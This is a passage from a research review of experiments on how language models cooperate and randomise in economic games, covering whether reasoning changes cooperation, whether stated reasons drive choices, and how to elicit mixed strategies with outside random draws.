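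The cooperative action was always labeled Option A and listed first, and Li and Shirado report no version with the order swapped. Some of the initial cooperation may therefore have come from a habit of choosing A, which reasoning then weakened. But the dictator game has no lettered options, and giving still fell in all four pairs, so position and label bias can't fully explain the results.

Li and Shirado also tested what happens when such models play together. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but GPT-4o then contributed less too, and the group earned less overall.

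Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The copies also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them within each group.

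The four conventional models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, with Llama-3.3-70B contributing the most. OpenAI's reasoning models averaged 5.4 to 12.6 tokens. The lowest contributor, o1-mini, contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, which the conventional models never did.

This is evidence about particular reasoning models more than about reasoning itself. The prompts asked every model to justify its decision, so the conventional models also wrote out reasons. And o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run in which contributions swung up and down, so it is weak evidence that more reasoning helps, but these results don't support the idea that more reasoning makes a model more selfish.

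#### Newer tests

Research from 2026 suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the situation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested seven open models in four social dilemmas, which they played against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. It varied how many past rounds the models could see and whether they used chain-of-thought. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. The paper also reports drops in cooperation of 77 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 65 for Gemma 3 12B.

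These figures come from whichever game affected each model most. For Llama-3.3-70B that was a trust game, and in the other three games it cooperated 100% of the time even with reasoning. The history a model reasons about also seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 past rounds in the trust game with invented records of cooperation, models became much more cooperative while still reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model finds it easier to justify retaliating when it writes out its partner's past defections. If so, reasoning amplifies whatever the history contains and doesn't push towards selfishness by itself.

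de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found no general decline in cooperation. They gave older models without built-in reasoning and newer models with it a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a programmed partner. The newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated in 57%, 52% and 54% of rounds. The older ones ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5.

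These averages combine very different rates for different partners. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with one programmed to exploit them. These models differed most from one another in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. In that round, with the generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

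The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the better action whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match an uncooperative partner. The newer models cooperated 100% of the time. Both groups favoured the same action, but the newer models chose it more reliably, as we would expect if reasoning removes mistakes. However, the newer models still did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced their reasoning, so part of the improvement probably came from training.

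The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in a single model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* does this with two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its standard mode and 26.5% in its thinking mode. The two modes of Claude Haiku 4.5 were even closer, at 39.3% and 39.8%. Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and the company that made a model explained more of this variation than whether the model could reason. Models in standard mode could also write visible reasoning before choosing, so comparing the two modes may understate the difference between a reasoned answer and a one-letter answer.

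The 2025 claim is therefore too broad. Reasoning can turn a cooperative model selfish, as it did in the experiments with GPT-4o and the two larger Llama models, but some models keep the same preference and others become more cooperative when the payoffs favor it. Even in lotteries, which involve no other player, Ge and colleagues found that asking for a different type of explanation changed the choice.

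### Do the stated reasons cause the choice?

A model that writes "I will defect because it pays more" and then defects may have chosen for that reason, or it may have been going to defect anyway and added the sentence as a justification. This matters for the view that the reasoned answer is the real one, since that view is appealing partly because researchers can read the reasons.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, an early study by Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), ran a game 1,000 times with each of eight models. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 19 is therefore the best reply to someone who asks for 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on. GPT-4 mostly chose high numbers such as 19.

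When the researchers asked GPT-4 why it had chosen 19, it said that it was averse to losses. This makes sense in the ordinary game, where asking for 19 gives up one shekel and asking for 15 gives up five. They also ran a variant in which every request from 11 to 19 carries the same fixed cost. A player who avoided low numbers only because of their cost would have less reason to do so here, but GPT-4's choices didn't change.

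The mismatch is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If GPT-4 predicted that the other player would ask for 20, 19 was still the best reply in the variant, whatever weight it gave to losses. Human players' choices didn't change significantly either, and GPT-4 gave its explanation only after choosing. The experiment is useful for its method, which uses a model's stated reason to predict what it will do when the game changes and then tests that prediction.

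Even when a model gives its reasons before it chooses, a match between the two doesn't prove that the reasons caused the choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' written justifications. Models that became more cooperative over time used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than those that drifted towards defection, but the same tendency could have produced both the arguments and the contributions. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts from agents in a task where agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining, which fits its failure to cooperate. GPT-4.1-mini wrote almost nothing about either and still did badly, because it wasn't competent enough at the task.

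A stronger test changes the reasoning and leaves everything else alone. In the formula from the start of the report, P(J | prompt, r) is the probability of answering J after a reasoning text r. If the text makes no difference, this probability stays the same whatever r contains. A researcher could take a finished argument in the Stag Hunt, change "the other player will probably choose Stag" to "the other player will probably choose Hare", and let the model give its final letter. Suppose the model chose Stag 95% of the time after the original text. A drop to 10% after the edit would show that the stated belief strongly affects the choice, while a drop to only 90% would show that it has little effect. The researcher could also cut the text off halfway, or delete it, to see how early the model had settled on its answer.

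*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found that deleting the reasoning often makes little difference on ordinary benchmark questions. This may not carry over to games, because a model can often have the answer to a factual question before it starts writing.

Experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the text can matter more in a game. They read the logits at the end of a prompt that already included the instruction to think step by step. At that point, Llama-3-70B still gave cooperation a probability of 0.82 against defection. In actual play with the same instruction, it wrote out its reasoning and then defected nearly every time. This suggests that the change came from what the model wrote and not just from being told to reason. The comparison isn't exact, because the readings used invented histories and left out the usual chat formatting.

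Liu and colleagues came closer to a direct test by changing how a model reasons. They collected reasoning texts from the public goods game that looked ahead to future rounds, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them. They picked the texts for their style of reasoning and not for the action at the end. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose in all four games, although it had trained on only one:

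| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a price, and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense. The cooperative action has a different label from the one in the training texts, so the model can't simply have memorised a label. But 98% of the selected texts ended in cooperation, so the training could have taught the model to cooperate in general, with the forward-looking arguments as a side effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their selection doesn't rule this out. It would help to train a second copy of the model on texts that end in cooperation just as often but use a different style of reasoning. If that copy cooperated just as much, the style of reasoning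 would probably not be what changed the choices.

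## Games in which one fixed choice is a mistake

Some decisions work only if other people can't predict them. If a tax office always audits the same kind of firm, other firms learn that they can cheat, and if a shop holds a sale on the same date every year, customers learn to wait for it. In these games, a model that gives the same answer every time is playing badly, however sensible its reasons. Researchers should try to extract a stable distribution, in which the model's action varies between plays but the probability of each action stays the same, however the options are ordered or labelled.

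### Working out the right mix

Foster's November 2026 experiments used an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's prize comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The base prize u was $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. Let r be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's average prizes are then:

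Left: ru + 2u(1 − r) = u(2 − r)

Right: 2ur + u(1 − r) = u(1 + r)

If r is above 1/2, Column does better with Right, but Row would then want to switch to Bottom. If r is below 1/2, Column does better with Left, but Row would then want to switch to Top. r = 1/2 is the only value at which neither player has a reason to switch.

Now let c be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's average prizes are:

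Top: kuc + u(1 − c) = u[1 + (k − 1)c]

Bottom: uc + 2u(1 − c) = u(2 − c)

These are equal when kc = 1, so Column should play Left with probability 1/k. Each player's mix therefore depends on the other player's prizes. As k rises, Row should still play Top half the time, even though Top becomes more tempting. Column should play Left less often, going from half the time at k = 2 to one time in eight at k = 8.

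With k = 8 and a base prize of $10, Row averages $18.75 and Column averages $15 in equilibrium. Suppose Row always plays Top in the hope of winning $80. If Column knows this, Column will play Right, and Row will get $10 while Column gets $20.

The loss depends on whether Column can predict Row's choice. Against a Column player who flips a coin, Top averages $45 and Bottom $15, so Row should always play Top. Foster's prompts described a single decision against a stranger, which makes a fixed choice easier to defend. The case for mixing is stronger when an opponent can learn how the model plays from other copies of it.

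### What the models chose

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The open-weight models answered both immediately and after reasoning, while the commercial models answered only after reasoning. Foster sent each of the 12 counterbalanced versions of a prompt to the open-weight models 40 times and to the commercial models 10 times. Pooling the three base prizes gives 1,440 open-weight replies or 360 commercial replies for each role and value of k. The prompts didn't mention randomising.

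When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row, with a base prize of $100 and k = 2, it chose whichever action was listed first in all 480 replies. Top was listed first in half of the prompts, so the model chose Top 50.0% of the time on average, which is the equilibrium probability. The design nearly guarantees that figure at k = 2, because exchanging both players' actions leaves the game unchanged and each prompt is counted once with the actions exchanged and once without. The design doesn't guarantee 50.0% at k = 4, but Gemma 4 again chose the first action every time and averaged 50.0%.

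Reasoning made Row's play nearly deterministic. The table gives the percentages for reasoned answers:

| Model | Row plays Top, k = 4 | Row plays Top, k = 8 | Column plays Left, k = 4 | Column plays Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Equilibrium* | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
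| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At k = 8, all six models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Foster took the game from a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which 96% of the human subjects also chose Top. When Qwen3.8 played Row at k = 8, two replies to the same prompt agreed 60% of the time if it answered immediately and 99% of the time if it reasoned first. By the usual measure of decisiveness, reasoning greatly improved its play.

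Foster read 68 reasoned replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8 to find out how the models reached these choices. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all 20 from Haiku as Column, the model worked out an equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action, although in three replies Haiku got its own probability wrong or left it unfinished. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

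That remark is fair, because the prompt asked for one letter and gave the model no way to report a mix. The models' reasoning is also partly right, since both actions earn the same on average in equilibrium and a player making one decision has no reason to prefer either. But the models broke the tie in ways an opponent could learn. In many replies as Column, they chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, which turns "play Right seven times in eight" into "play Right". In others, they chose Left because it gave the two players more money in total.

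Gemma 4 and Haiku came close to the equilibrium percentages as Column partly because their replies were divided between these two arguments. Their replies varied even when the prompt was the same, which an opponent would find harder to exploit than a fixed choice. But the variation hardly depended on the game. When the equilibrium probability of Left halved, Gemma 4's rate of choosing Left fell only from 16.2% to 14.7%.

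Gemini's reasoning as Row contradicted its play as Column. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and it always played Right at k = 4 and k = 8. A Row player who knew how Gemini played Column would choose Bottom.

### When the prompt supplies the probabilities

A model may play badly because it picks the wrong mix or because it can't carry out the right one. Foster separated these with a task that had no opponent or prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probabilities and the models' actual rates:

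| Model | Immediate answers | Reasoned answers | Reasoned answers with a random-number tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 18.2 | 17.63 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8 | 9.1 | 18.37 | 1.37 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 29.8 | 18.74 | 1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 16.80 | 2.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | not tested | 18.65 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | 15.50 | 3.00 |

A player who always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would have an error of 15.4. The models' errors with reasoning are close to that because they did almost exactly this. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter. Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the instructions would have produced about 166. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's error but reduced Nemotron's. Without reasoning, Nemotron had favoured whichever letter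 the instruction named, even when the stated probability was 1%.

About 65% of Gemma 4's reasoned replies described the result of an imaginary draw, such as a die roll, according to a keyword search. These draws can't have been fair, because the model always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal.

Raising the temperature doesn't always help. It cut the error of Qwen3.8's immediate answers from 17.6 at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, but did almost nothing for Gemma 4's. A higher temperature pushes the probability of each action towards one half, which is the wrong direction if a model already plays an action too often when it should be rare. When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Column at k = 8, it played Left 28.1% of the time at the lowest temperature and 31.7% at the highest usable one, while the target was 12.5%.

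#### Showing the model its past choices

Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row, with a list of their earlier choices in the prompt. When the stated probability was one half, this brought the rates for five of the six models to between 49% and 55%. They achieved this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, but a fair coin would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48 sequences.

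When the stated probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Chance would produce about 12 such sequences. The commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the likelier letter. A model that alternates has the right overall rate, but an opponent who has seen its last move can guess the next one.

Other experiments have found the same habit. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for sequences of ten random numbers from 0 to 10. Sequences from the versions trained as assistants most often had no repeats, while truly random sequences and those from the base model most often had three.

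### A random-number tool

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model could request up to four numbers, or none, and it chose how to turn a number into a letter and what to answer. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and Haiku's error fell from 16.80 to 2.13 points. Sampling noise alone would produce an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the open-weight ones, so all six followed the stated probabilities about as closely as the test could detect.

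Results in the game were mixed. The table shows how often each model requested a number at k = 4 and k = 8, and its average distance from equilibrium, in percentage points, over all values of k. It also shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn against the model. To estimate that gain, Foster used half of the model's replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then tested that action on the other half.

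| Model | Used the tool, k = 4 and 8 | Distance: without tool → with tool | Opponent's gain: without tool → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 17.31 → 2.22 | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 25.19 → 5.43 | 56.2% → 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 19.49 → 4.81 | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 22.23 → 8.46 | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 17.08 → 12.04 | 15.9% → 6.6% |
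| Gemma 4 | 7% | 18.45 → 19.14 | 24.1% → 11.1% |

The tool supplies randomness, but the model still has to decide to randomise and choose the right probabilities. Gemma 4 used the tool mainly when the payoffs favoured neither option. It did so in 98% of decisions at k = 2, but stopped once k made Top look better. Nemotron used the tool nearly every time, but with the wrong probabilities. At k = 8, it played Left in 30.6% of its replies as Column, compared with an equilibrium rate of 12.5%.

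With the tool, Gemma 4's distance from equilibrium rose slightly even though the opponent's gain more than halved. The distance is calculated from pooled rates, which matched equilibrium perfectly at k = 2 while the model was just choosing the first action. The tool removed this habit, which an opponent could exploit.

An earlier experiment, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), also separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Five models each raced seven horses in a game where picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before every move, the software privately suggested a randomly drawn horse to each model, which the model could use or ignore. The weaker models mostly ignored the suggestion. The stronger ones followed it mainly when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium, and less when they faced a weak opponent whose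 habits they could exploit, which is a good reason not to randomise. However, the measure counts only agreement with the suggested horse, so a model that randomised in its own way would appear not to be randomising.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Several other studies have found that models can name the right probabilities and still fail to follow them. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told models to answer "1" 49% of the time and got "0" nearly every time. They also gave models a genetics problem where the best policy was to assign a reading to gene A with a probability of 40%. All five models tested worked this out but nearly always answered B.

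Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, showed what this can cost. They told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who has watched the guard will pick the server it inspects least, and succeeds with probability:

1 − (lowest inspection rate)

With equal rates, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Against the models' actual choices over 1,024 requests, the attacker succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. The prompt had already given the models the right strategy, so the whole loss came from failing to carry it out.

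Reading token probabilities instead of sampling doesn't solve this problem. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a review of such errors, notes that a model can correctly repeat a coin's bias while its token probabilities don't match it. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 between GPT-4o's top two logits on some tasks of this kind. Under softmax, a gap of 14 becomes a 70–30 split at a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 16.5, but the interface allowed at most 2.

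When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw one answer at a time from five stated distributions, its average error was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the error only to 0.43. When they asked the model to write out the distribution instead, the error was 0.03, but the prompt already contained the answer. Their survey test is better evidence because the model had to supply the probabilities itself. Its error was 0.22 when it described how Americans would answer and 0.46 when the researchers collected simulated answers one by one.

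Instruction tuning, which makes models worse at following stated probabilities, also makes them easier to beat in games. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read its move probabilities and choose the best counter. A player choosing uniformly at random would break even on average. Per hundred rounds, the base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's instruction-tuned version lost 50 more than it won.

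#### Making randomness from text

Models can randomise without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and then calculate their choice from it. To choose heads about 30% of the time, for example, a model might add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the total by ten and choose heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2.

This works because small biases cancel out over a long string. Suppose that each character has an odd code 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of n codes is even is:

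P(even) = [1 + (1 − 2 × 0.7)ⁿ] / 2

For one character this is 30%, and for ten it is 50.005%. The characters in real strings aren't fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable calculation still comes close to the target under weaker conditions.

With this method, DeepSeek-R1 followed a 30–70 split about as well as a standard random-number generator. It also roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, whereas it lost overall when the prompt only told it to choose randomly. GPT-4o improved greatly too, although Jang and colleagues had found that giving it a sampling procedure barely helped. This is probably because their procedure relied on a single random number, and GPT-4o picks 42 in 78% of cases when asked for a number between 1 and 100. This method uses a long string instead, so the result doesn't depend on any one token.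 It is less reliable for models below about 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong, and for any model that uses only the first character of the string.

### How to elicit a strategy

These results favour asking the model for a strategy and leaving the randomising to ordinary software:

1. **Ask for probabilities.** Let the model reason, then have it end with a line such as "J: 50%, F: 50%" instead of a letter. This gives a model that has worked out the mix a way to report it.
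2. **Check them.** Counterbalance the order and labels, and make sure the numbers add up to 100%. Then calculate what an opponent who knew them could earn. If Row states 70% for Top in Foster's game, Column earns 1.7u by always playing Right, which is 13% more than the equilibrium 1.5u.
3. **Draw the action outside the model.** Generate a new random number x between 0 and 1 for each decision, and play J if x is below J's stated probability. Keep the number hidden from the opponent, and don't let the model revise the result.

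If the stated probabilities differ between versions of the prompt, the researcher can average them and report the spread. A majority vote over actions would erase the mix. If the right probabilities are already known, Foster suggests prescribing them and supplying the random numbers, so that the model doesn't have to choose a strategy. Foster did not test the three steps together in the game, but the reasoned replies suggest that several of the models could manage the first.

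The main limit is that stated probabilities may not match what the model would do by itself. Gemma 4 could work out that Row should play Top half the time and then play it in more than 99% of replies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions correlated with the measured rates at only 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact questions. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. None of the nine tests was a game like matching pennies, but the result gives little reason to trust a model's forecast of its own play.

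A model's internal activity can also contain more information about a game's equilibrium than its stated probabilities do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a linear formula applied to the models' internal activity estimated mixed equilibria more accurately than the models did when asked.

If software draws the action using the probabilities a model states, those probabilities become the strategy, and the researcher needs to know only whether it is a good one. To predict how an agent will act without such software, someone has to count its choices. One test in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) could be adapted to measure the difference. It compares the probabilities a model predicts it will give after reasoning about a dilemma with those it actually gives. For a game, the comparison should also include the actions the model then chooses, since it may reason its way to the right probabilities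 and still not follow them.
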